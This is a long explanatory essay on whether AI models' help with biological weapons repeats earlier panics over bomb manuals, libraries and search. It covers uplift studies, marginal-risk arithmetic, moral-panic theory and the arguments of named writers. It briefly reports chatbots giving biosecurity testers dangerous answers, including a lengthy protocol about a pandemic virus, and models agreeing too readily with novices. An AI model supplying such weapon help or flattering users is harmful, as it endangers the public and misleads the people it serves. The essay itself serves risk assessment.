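# Dangerous knowledge from AI models and earlier alarms over open information

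## The comparison and the terms it needs

People have debated whether open access to information through libraries, encyclopaedias and the web helps people build weapons. They now debate the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the spring of 1995, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California tried to outlaw some of the bomb-making instructions circulating online. Since 2023 there has been a similar dispute about AI, focused on biological weapons instead of homemade bombs. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that people could soon misuse AI to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". In November Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives.

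Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, compared the two episodes and noted that homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people when Congress took up the matter, while an AI-assisted biological attack was still hypothetical in 2023. There has still been no such attack, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives as the reason smart people still can't agree on how worried to be. Without casualties to argue from, people in the present debate have to rely mostly on tests and estimates, so their conclusions depend heavily on what exactly they are estimating.

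### From a page to a model's answer

A large language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, software runs through an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and at each point the model produces a guess at the next word or piece of a word. The software compares the guess with the word that really follows and nudges the parameters so that the right word becomes a little likelier next time. Over trillions of words this leaves a compressed, lossy trace of the text in the parameters: facts that many pages repeat, the usual order of an explanation, the way one field's methods carry over to another field's problems. The model keeps no shelf of pages to look things up in, although it can reproduce some passages that recur often in its training text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain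 requests. (Refusals, along with filters and the reporting of dangerous requests, go by the name of safeguards.)

A model builds its answer to a question piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question and the answer so far. Many chatbots now also search the web and use the results in their answers.

A printed page is the same for every reader. It was written for a particular audience, perhaps specialists, and anyone else has to find it, understand it and work out whether it applies to their case. A search engine helps only with finding it. *Biosecurity and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Google, which returns ten pages loosely related to the topic, with ChatGPT, which can interpolate between sources. A user can also ask the model again about a part they didn't understand, or describe what went wrong and ask why. However, a model's answer often has no author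 whose competence anyone could check, and it may contain fluently worded errors that a beginner would struggle to catch.

Web search and language models also now overlap. Transformer counts the AI-written overviews above search results among the language models that people use every day, often for free. "Searching the web" in 2026 may therefore include reading a model's answer, so anyone comparing the two has to separate them deliberately.

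### Terms for what a model adds

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate work but can also help someone cause serious harm. An example is how a virus passes from one host to another, which vaccine researchers need to know. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the term for information that language models may make easier for non-experts to get, but adds that much of it, perhaps all, is already available to anyone with better-than-average search skills. Both claims can be true, because a public fact can still be hard for most people to find, understand or use.

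Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. A typical uplift study gives two groups the same task and web access, but gives only one group a model. The group without the model is the internet-only baseline. Researchers often recruit novices, people with little or no training in the relevant science, because the worry is largely about people who could not have managed alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists expert ratings and statistical tests, which can form part of such studies, among the main ways to measure added capability. Uplift studies are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the paper suggests this is because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk of rare and very damaging events, so researchers measure uplift in the meantime.

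A broader term is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They asked how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. On their account, an open model that supplies biological information also found on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

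The answer depends a lot on the baseline used for comparison. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared AI companies' published danger thresholds and found that they don't all use the same one. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks compares the harm with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do and name no baseline, though OpenAI elsewhere uses "marginal risk" to let its assessment depend on what other developers do. That use can mislead, because if the baseline includes every model already on the market, each new release may add very little risk while the total added risk compared with the web alone keeps growing. For a comparison with libraries and search engines, the baseline that matters is the web without a model.

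Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from other people. OODA Loop's *Biological Smoke Detectors* notes that reading about a liver transplant does not make anyone a surgeon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Matsakis that tacit knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile. If she is right, a model could supply most of the written knowledge a novice lacks but little of the practical skill. Researchers can detect that lack of skill by studying novices in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials, but not by giving them a written test.

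### What makes an alarm a moral panic

People who think that the AI concern repeats earlier alarms often call it a moral panic. Marc Andreessen used the phrase about fears of AI in general in a 2023 essay for his venture-capital firm, a16z. In everyday use it means little more than "people are overreacting". Sociologists define it more precisely, and their definition shows what someone who makes the charge has to prove.

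The British sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its standard meaning in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He had studied the reaction to seaside scuffles in the early 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, and thought it was far out of proportion to the scuffles. In the pattern he described, people come to see some condition, event or group as a threat to society's values, the mass media present it in stereotyped form, and editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it. Accredited experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and the matter fades or gets worse, sometimes leading to new laws.

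Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this sequence into a checklist in 1994. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out their five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about what some group does and what will come of it. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying give evidence of this.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Cohen's name for such a group is "folk devils".
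- Consensus: society, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- Disproportion: the worry exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the panic flares up quickly and subsides quickly, though the same issue may return later.

Four of these criteria describe the reaction without showing whether it was justified. A well-founded alarm over a contaminated medicine would also involve concern, anger at the manufacturer and broad agreement, and would die down after the recall. Only disproportion compares the reaction with the danger, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the concept depends on it. The AI case fits some of the other criteria poorly, since companies that build the models are among those raising the alarm, experts disagree openly, and the argument has gone on for more than three years. But whether the alarm is justified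 depends on whether it is proportionate to the danger, however well or poorly the case fits the other four.

Some sociologists doubt that anyone can tell whether an alarm is out of proportion to the threat. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, answers critics who say both that disproportion is impossible to measure and that the public fear of LSD in the 1960s was a reasonable response to the drug. He points out that these claims contradict each other. Likewise, someone who thinks the added risk from chatbots is unknowable cannot call the alarm either excessive or proportionate. Goode himself compares LSD with alcohol, which did as much harm or more but drew far less outrage, and he takes that gap as evidence of disproportion. He adds that disproportion does not make the activity harmless. Andreessen concedes something similar, that a panic may inflate what began as a legitimate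 concern.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, is more cautious. He thinks researchers can measure rates of conduct, damage and even the size of some risks, but warns that disputes over proportion tend to be intractable when they concern a potential threat. He also describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that the claims about child pornography on the web were overblown, and came away convinced that the problem was real and neglected. Jenkins had material to examine, but there is no such stock of cases for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the dispute over them is close to the kind Garland describes as hard to settle.

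Alarm about AI should be in proportion to marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds. A deliberately caused epidemic would be terrible whether or not a chatbot had helped, so fear of bioterrorism could be reasonable even if fear of chatbots was not.

### Two meanings of "different in kind"

The opposing claim, that AI models differ in kind from libraries and search engines, is ambiguous. It may mean that models create a new way to cause harm, or that they change the difficulty of an old way so much that the old policy no longer suits it.

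The 1995 debate contained an early version of the second claim. The Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) reports that opponents objected that anyone could learn to make a bomb from an encyclopaedia. Feinstein replied that encyclopaedic information was different from instructions, and that computers could distribute instructions within minutes. Her claim was about a change in form and speed, not a new weapon, and she considered that change large enough to justify some restriction on speech.

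Much of what people say about chatbots also concerns wider access to help that already exists. *Biosecurity and AI* describes a future system that watches a would-be terrorist through a camera and coaches each step of the work. A willing human expert could already do this, so although the product would be new, what would change is how many people could get such help, and at what price. The design of harmful compounds or proteins that appear in no publication fits the first meaning better. The Bulletin mentions this as a possible use of AI, and treats separately the easier access to existing knowledge that models like ChatGPT may give.

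The second meaning can justify policy at least as well as the first, because laws routinely set thresholds on a scale. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two recent AI statutes, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. But anyone who relies on the second meaning needs an estimate of size, and pointing to a novel feature of chatbots doesn't provide one.

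### The quantity in dispute

In its simplest form the estimate looks like this:

added expected harm = *N* × (*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>web</sub>) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people who try in a year, *p*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that an attempt succeeds with an AI model, *p*<sub>web</sub> is the chance with the web alone, and *h* is the harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try each year, that a model raises their chance from 1% to 2%, and that each success does 10 units of harm. The added harm is 100 × 0.01 × 10, or 10 units a year. The difference *p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>web</sub> would be negative if a model led novices into enough errors that they would not have made with a textbook.

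An uplift study measures only the bracketed term, the change in the chance of success. This is a limitation because AI could also change how many people try. Suppose the same 100 people still have a 1% chance of success, but the apparent ease of asking a chatbot tempts another 100 with the same chance into trying. The simple formula gives zero because the chance has not changed. The true addition is 200 × 0.01 × 10 minus 100 × 0.01 × 10, which is again 10 units, and no comparison of two groups of volunteers would reveal it. Anterola and colleagues therefore use a fuller form. They multiply attempts, chance of success and harm per success with AI, subtract the same product without AI, and add up the results over every route an attacker might take. A new way of causing harm then appears as a route whose baseline is zero.

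When an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Anterola and colleagues use this method for cyberattacks. Suppose that a plan has a 20% chance of being sound, and that a novice with a sound plan has a 1% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 0.8%. The risk per attempt has quadrupled, but more than 99 attempts in 100 still fail, so people can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Whether this is alarming depends on *N* and *h*, and *h* might be enormous for a pathogen that could spread from person to person.

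Nobody has filled in the formula for biology with defensible numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support even a minimum threshold. Without those numbers, people have taken three views. The first is that this is the old panic again, because the knowledge was already public and a chatbot adds too little to warrant new restrictions. The second is that AI models differ in kind, because they can tutor people tirelessly and so give them abilities that written material alone never did. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology. The third view, which Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues apply to biology, is that the added risk has to be measured, and that no confident answer is possible without both a sound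 account of how a model would raise the risk and a robust way to test it.

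## The view that this is the old panic again

People who think the alarm over chatbots repeats earlier ones seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several writers, it has five premises:

1. The information is already public. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn sees no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when readers can turn to an encyclopaedia "with only a little inconvenience".
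2. Information was never the main obstacle. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, hold that knowledge is insufficient without practical skill, which people acquire only through long trial and error.
3. Earlier predictions of mass harm failed. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic".
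4. The alarm serves those who voice it. Andreessen sees "self-interested opportunists" behind the campaign for AI rules, chiefly company heads who would like the state to shut out their competitors.
5. Restriction burdens science and open software. Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", and 1a3orn wants policymakers to count the cures that open models might speed up.

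People who hold this view conclude that chatbots add too little risk to warrant new restrictions. Only their claims about public information and practical obstacles directly address the size of the added risk. The history of false alarms and the motives of those raising the alarm are reasons to distrust people who say the risk is large, and the drawbacks of restrictions affect how large it would have to be to justify them.

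### What the holders of the view claim

Andreessen is the best known of these writers, but he accepts less of the argument than his reputation suggests. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described his essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI. Andreessen rejects four of the five fears he discusses: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, misuse, calling it "the one I actually agree with". He writes that there is "no question" AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

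Andreessen objects to the remedy. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, so no government could restrict it as tightly as plutonium without totalitarian control of computers. He adds that making a bioweapon is already a crime and that governments could use AI for biological defence. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that chatbots considerably raise the risk of an attack, so his essay gives little support to the claim that the added risk is small.

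1a3orn addresses the added risk more directly, with two tests for anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models on biological grounds. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides, or will provide, information that people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that the lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn compares this to atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

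1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Many led back to one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. A later paper, apparently by the same team, also lacked one. 1a3orn thought the best of the cited evidence was a set of statements from Anthropic, but nobody outside the company could see the data behind them.

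This was a fair criticism of the research available in 2023, but it shows only that nobody had demonstrated a large added risk. A study without a comparison group can't show that the added risk is small either, and 1a3orn grants that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence". Despite the essay's title, 1a3orn spends much of it demanding better measurement.

Readers on the forum where it appeared also disputed its account of the policy paper. One said the paper did not recommend banning existing models. Another quoted a footnote saying that developers should assess a model's risks and be willing to withhold it if they outweigh the benefits. A third complained that open-source advocates mock the idea that "a little chatbot that has the same information as a library" could cause a disaster, when the worry is about later, more capable models. A reader said that people worried about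 the risks also confused current models with future ones, citing a biosecurity author who had apparently claimed that Meta's release of Llama 2, an open-weight model, had already harmed everyone on Earth.

Lentzos and colleagues are more guarded than either Andreessen or the headlines they criticise. In September 2024 they thought the AI of the time was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons within the next few years, and they called the anticipated risk hypothetical. They pointed out that such attacks have been extremely rare and that some of the key scientific and technological developments of the past two decades had not been used in weapons. But they warned against apathy as well as hyperbole, expected AI to pose other challenges as it matured, and asked for structured assessments. Their judgment can't settle an argument about the models of 2026, because they were assessing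 the AI that existed two years earlier.

Other sceptics have been more confident. a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an opinion piece from the end of 2024, describes AI as apparently "tremendously safe". It also says that people should keep AI's potential benefits in view until they have a reasonable understanding of its marginal risk. The second statement weakens the first, because if the marginal risk is not yet understood, nobody has shown that it is small.

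### How much inconvenience a model removes

In April 2026 the news site SFist summarised a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described alarming answers from chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

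Two of these companies had earlier explained why it might not be reassuring that information is public. In a 2023 assessment of GPT-4, quoted by Lentzos and colleagues, OpenAI said a key driver of risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that non-experts could understand, reducing the time they spent on research. Amodei went further in his testimony to Congress that year. *Propaganda or Science* quotes him as saying that certain steps require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that AI systems could already fill in some of them, though incompletely and unreliably. The companies' statements need not contradict each other, since the answers the experts collected may all have been public. But on OpenAI's earlier account, a public answer could still add to the risk.

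The tax code is public too, and people still pay accountants to find the relevant rules, combine them and apply them to their case. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, was alarmed for a similar reason. He told the Times that the chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. Every fact in its answers might have been on the web, but a search engine is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to search for. His account is one expert's impression, though, and it doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers.

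1a3orn's phrase "only a little inconvenience" therefore leaves the main question open, because people disagree about how much inconvenience a model removes. The later chatbot study made much the same point in response to critics who asked about search engines. It did not claim that the information was otherwise unattainable, only that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior."

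1a3orn answered with a parody set in a world where nobody invented Google's search method until 2020. In it, worried researchers write the same paragraph about search engines, which spare people from having to go through printed journals. Few readers would conclude from it that governments should ban search.

The parody rebuts the claim that "easier" is enough to justify a ban, but it doesn't show that easier access has no effect. Search engines may have helped a few dangerous people and still been worth having, in which case the right question about chatbots is again how large the effect is. 1a3orn partly concedes this by asking whether a model's introduction to biotechnology would be more than a "fifteen-minute bump" for someone who already had the textbooks.

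The claim about obstacles has a similar gap. 1a3orn argues that if something other than knowledge makes up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. But when an attack needs several steps, the chances of completing each step multiply, so shares of difficulty are a poor guide to the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 gets through the practical work, and that half of the people who try can already put together a sound plan from the web. A model that gave everyone a sound plan would raise successes from 5 to 10 in every 10,000 attempts, and it would double them however hard the practical work was. If 99 people in 100 could already put together a sound plan, the same model would increase successes by only about 1%.

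Hard practical work keeps the total number of successes low, which is a real reason for calm. But how much a model multiplies that total depends on how many people would have got the plan right without it. Only tests can show that number, which can't be inferred from the fact that the information is public.

### Two theories of technology panics

The claim about earlier false alarms draws on academic work about why people fear new technologies. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. American households owned 44 million radios by then, up from 6,000 in 1922. Concern about radio has since practically disappeared, but people have asked nearly identical questions about comic books, television, video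 games and social media.

Orben, a psychologist, explains the repetition as a cycle of four stages. A technology spreads, and people link it to some social change that already worries them. Politicians gain attention by taking up the concern, but they leave the answers to scientists. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they return to the same basic questions. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and concern, funding and research shift to a newer technology before the results are ready.

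Orben's theory predicts that alarm will recur and that research on it will be slow and repetitive. The chatbot studies of 2023 fit the second prediction fairly well, since researchers tested a new information technology without comparing it with the one it might replace. But the theory doesn't predict that each alarm will be false. Orben writes that evidence didn't ease the public's concern in any of her cases; people moved on to the next technology. If so, an alarm's fading is poor evidence that it was unfounded. She also discusses the possibility that a society that waits for proof of harm will find the technology too entrenched to control, so her work doesn't support ignoring early warnings.

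Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, is more hostile to regulation. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He thinks such panics depend on "threat inflation", a term from foreign-policy studies for elites' attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. In his account, advocacy groups, the press, politicians and companies reinforce one another's fears, which leads to hasty proposals for laws. The panic eventually passes. Thierer offers several guesses about why (newer fears crowd out the old one, the press loses interest, people adapt) but leaves the question to later research.

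His examples mostly concern the internet. In 1995, the year of the dispute over online bomb-making instructions, a law journal published a study by Martin Rimm claiming that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. *Time* put the subject on its cover. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress still quoted its figures in the debate over a law against indecent material online. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted for a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries, largely out of fear that strangers would use the networks to abduct children. A federal study had estimated that only 115 of about 150,200 child abductions fitted the stereotype of a stranger taking a child far away. In 2011 newspapers reported that a Russian cyberattack had caused a pump to fail at a water utility in Illinois. Investigators found that a contractor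 had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated reason.

These cases are good evidence that officials and journalists can accept a false claim about technology and act on it before anyone checks it. They are little help in estimating how often alarms are false, because Thierer chose them to illustrate inflated fear. The water-pump report was wrong, but the kind of attack it described was possible. It came soon after Stuxnet, a real cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, and some headlines compared the two.

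Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic also doesn't require the alarm to be out of proportion to the threat, so it covers justified alarms as well as inflated ones. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses that definition to call 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for AI technopanics. A collection of extreme statements from those years can show that the reaction was intense, but showing that the threat was inflated would also require an estimate of the threat.

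### What past false alarms can show

A run of false alarms gives some reason to doubt the next one. If nine in ten earlier warnings from the same kind of source had proved wrong, it would be sensible to start out sceptical of the next. How sceptical to be depends on whether the earlier warnings resemble the new one and whether the tally includes those that proved correct.

In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs questions its reliance on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past fears about technology. He asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A list of mistaken warnings leaves out the correct ones, so nobody can use it to work out how often warnings are wrong.

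A bigger difficulty is that the alarm about chatbots and weapons may not resemble the earlier ones. Orben's cases concern the everyday effects of media on ordinary children, such as anxiety, aggression and addiction, whereas the worry about chatbots is that a tiny number of malicious users may gain a technical capability. Suppose that 5% of alarms about children's media proved right but 40% of alarms about weapons technology did (both figures are invented). Someone who thought the chatbot alarm equally likely to belong to either group should start with a 22.5% probability that it is right, more than four times the figure for children's media alone. Orben writes that each new technology shares more similarities than differences with its predecessors, but also that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects accurately.

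Earlier fears about published weapons information are a closer comparison than fears about radio, and a less comforting one. By the time Congress debated bomb-making instructions in 1995, homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people. This doesn't show that published instructions caused the deaths, but it makes it hard to count the debate among alarms over imaginary harms.

Rare disasters also leave less evidence than common harms. Preston reported an effect in more than half of the children she studied, so other researchers could look for it in any large group of listeners. If the true chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were 2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, three years would pass without an attack about 94% of the time (0.98³ ≈ 0.94). Three years without an attack would be almost as likely if the danger were serious as if it did not exist, so they should barely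 change anyone's mind.

In 2023, Amodei told Congress there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years if companies took no precautions. He was forecasting what models could do, which can be checked by testing them, so it would be equally wrong to count his warning as another failed prediction just because no attack has happened.

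### Who gains from the alarm

Andreessen's charge of self-interest uses an idea that Thierer traces to the economist Bruce Yandle. Under American alcohol prohibition, Baptists wanted the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are company heads who would gain from rules that smaller firms and open-source developers couldn't meet. He also counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. Thierer's earlier examples include sellers of age-verification software, who lobbied during the scare over social networks for laws requiring it.

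1a3orn also objects that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, had funded many of the organisations behind the cited papers. Its grants included about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where two authors of the student experiment worked, and at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggests that the funder may have wanted the truth and overlooked the missing comparison groups, or may have wanted papers that would support a policy it already favoured. The funding pattern is compatible with either explanation, and 1a3orn doesn't claim to know which is right.

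A newer version of the charge is that AI companies generate panic to advertise how powerful their models are. Combs reported this accusation in September 2026 in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, an article about an Anthropic report on people who had tried to misuse its models. The article names none of the accusers, but it quotes a user of X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions.

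The companies have an interest in being thought powerful, but also in being thought harmless, as their April 2026 statements about public information illustrate. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and Jacobs points out that Andreessen gets richer as AI succeeds but never examines his own motives as he does his opponents'. Almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain from some answer, so motives can't be used to decide which answer is right. Andreessen himself says that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough.

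Motive matters most when readers have to take a claim on trust. They have good reason to discount a company's summary of tests that no outsider can inspect, whether the summary is alarming or reassuring. If an experiment is published, other researchers can check whether it lacks a comparison group, as 1a3orn did, no matter who paid for it.

Weighing the harms of open models against their benefits also depends on the size of the risk. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn argues that even a hundred such attacks could be worth accepting if open models sped up cures for several cancers. One reader replied that Covid-19 was a better guide to the possible damage than anthrax, and that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably also be good enough to help a bioterrorist.

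## The view that AI models differ in kind

A model that only repeated its sources would be of little use to a cancer researcher or a bioterrorist. People who think AI models differ in kind from libraries and search engines usually grant that much of the relevant information is public. They argue that a model uses that information and helps the person asking in ways that a page or list of links does not.

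Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave an early version of the argument. He noted that models, unlike search engines, can draw together knowledge from many sources, adapt it to non-experts and point out things the user didn't know to ask about. He also thought they could become good at troubleshooting experiments and, later, at doing scientific work with little human input. That makes five claimed differences (a search engine here means one that returns only links, without an AI-written summary):

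- A model combines scattered sources. Its training text included many books and papers on a subject, and one answer can draw on all of them. A book holds what its author chose to put in, an encyclopaedia article summarises a subject without applying it, and a search engine leaves the reader to combine the pages.
- It fits the answer to the user. Whatever people type about their skill and equipment becomes part of the text on which the answer depends. Authors of books and encyclopaedia articles have to guess at their readers, and a search engine can at best find a page written for someone similar.
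- It diagnoses failures. A user can describe what went wrong or, with many models, upload a photograph. A book may list common faults, an encyclopaedia article seldom does, and a search engine finds accounts of other people's faults.
- It raises points the user did not ask about. Explanations in the training text often mention a hidden condition or a common mistake, so a model's answers often do too. Books and encyclopaedia articles can also do this, for readers who reach the right paragraph. A search engine works only from the words typed in.
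- As an agent, it does part of the work. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs, use websites and act on the results. Books, articles and links leave every step to the reader.

### A failed loaf of sourdough

A harmless example from baking shows all five. Suppose a beginner bakes a first sourdough loaf, which rises with a starter (a live culture of flour and water) instead of packaged yeast. The loaf comes out flat, dense and gummy.

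The beginner can borrow a good bread book from a library. It may have a page on faults that lists several possible causes of a dense loaf, such as a weak starter, too short a rise or too long a rise, but the author could not know which one would apply to the beginner's loaf. An encyclopaedia article on sourdough explains how wild yeast and bacteria ferment dough, but that doesn't help the beginner fix the loaf.

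A web search for "dense sourdough" returns plenty of pages, many with photographs to compare. Some advise a longer rise and others a shorter one, and both may be right for different loaves. A beginner may never look up the effect of a cold kitchen because they have no reason to suspect that it matters.

With a model, the beginner uploads a photograph of the cut loaf and types in the recipe, the timings and the kitchen's temperature, 17°C. The answer might be that the dough probably didn't ferment long enough, because the recipe assumed a kitchen at about 25°C and dough can take twice as long in a colder one. The model might also add, unprompted, a question about whether the starter doubles in size after feeding and a warning that cutting a hot loaf makes it gummy. If the next loaf also fails, the beginner can continue the conversation. An agent could also order a thermometer and put a baking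 schedule in the beginner's calendar, but the beginner would still have to shape the dough.

Bread is an easy test, however. Underfermented and overfermented loaves can look alike in a photograph, so the model's diagnosis might be wrong. But the baker can easily try again, because flour is cheap and the result is clear within a day or two. Models can also learn from the enormous amount people have written about sourdough. A task with expensive materials, ambiguous results and few written accounts would be much harder for both the model and its user.

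### Combining sources and fitting them to the user

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces of it separately, probably without success. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* explains that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information.

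The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives the example of a scientist in the American Midwest who asked Google's Deep Research for a laboratory protocol concerning a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The tool, which searches the web and writes up the results, gave him an 8,000-word answer. He thought it was not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone malicious considerably. Google replied that its newest models would no longer answer that request.

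The scientist's experience doesn't show whether the model helped by combining information or by finding it, though. A model may help mainly because it locates the right sources quickly, in which case it is a much better search engine. Researchers could test this on a harmless task by giving one group a model and another group a folder containing every source they need. If the folder group did as well, the benefit would lie in finding the sources, but if the model group did better, combining them would itself be useful.

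Amodei goes further, claiming that some steps aren't explained in any published source. In his Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he based this on six months of work by Anthropic with outside biosecurity experts. He described that work "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. He repeated the claim in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that genomes are freely available but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. He may be right, but outsiders can't check a claim about unnamed steps. To confirm it, independent experts with access to the details would have to search for the steps themselves and fail to find them.

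The evidence on tailoring answers to the user supports this view less. If tailoring works as Sandbrink expects, beginners should gain the most from it, since experts can already use a paper written for experts. But Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts test recent models, the models tended to speed up experts and confuse novices, partly by leaving out detail and agreeing too readily with the user. A direct test would let some novices talk with a model and give others a printout of the same model's best general answer. It would show that tailoring helps only if the novices who talked with the model did clearly better.

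### Help when something goes wrong

Troubleshooting is central to Amodei's case. "My concern is not merely fixed or static knowledge", he writes in the 2026 essay. He fears that a model could spend weeks or months guiding someone of average ability through a complicated process that would otherwise go wrong, much as a technical-support worker helps a customer fix a computer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also contrasts models with websites, which can't help in real time when someone gets stuck.

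Sandbrink illustrates the point with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist, a trained virologist, failed at a laboratory step even though he had the relevant written protocols. Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded if an AI assistant had helped him find the fault. Nobody can test that, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult failed for other reasons too.

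How much a model could have helped depends on what kind of know-how was missing. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and he expects AI assistants to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but seldom write down, and "communal" knowledge comes from combining several people's specialities. He thinks models could supply some of these last two kinds. In baking, the feel of well-kneaded dough would be somatic knowledge, and knowing which kitchen shelf is warmest would be weak tacit knowledge.

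Götting offers a possible explanation for how a model could acquire tacit knowledge without laboratory experience. He suggests that people call some knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold the pieces, so for it the knowledge may be written knowledge scattered across many texts.

Götting's team at SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to probe this. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the test's questions concern faults in complex laboratory work, often include images, and are meant to have answers that can't be found online. Leading models have outscored most of the specialists who took it. This is good evidence that models can diagnose a fault from a competent description. However, the question writers have already picked out the details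 that matter, which a novice at the bench may not notice or report. Confirmation would require that, among novices whose own practical work had failed, those with a model succeed more often at the next attempt than those with the web.

### What the user did not think to ask

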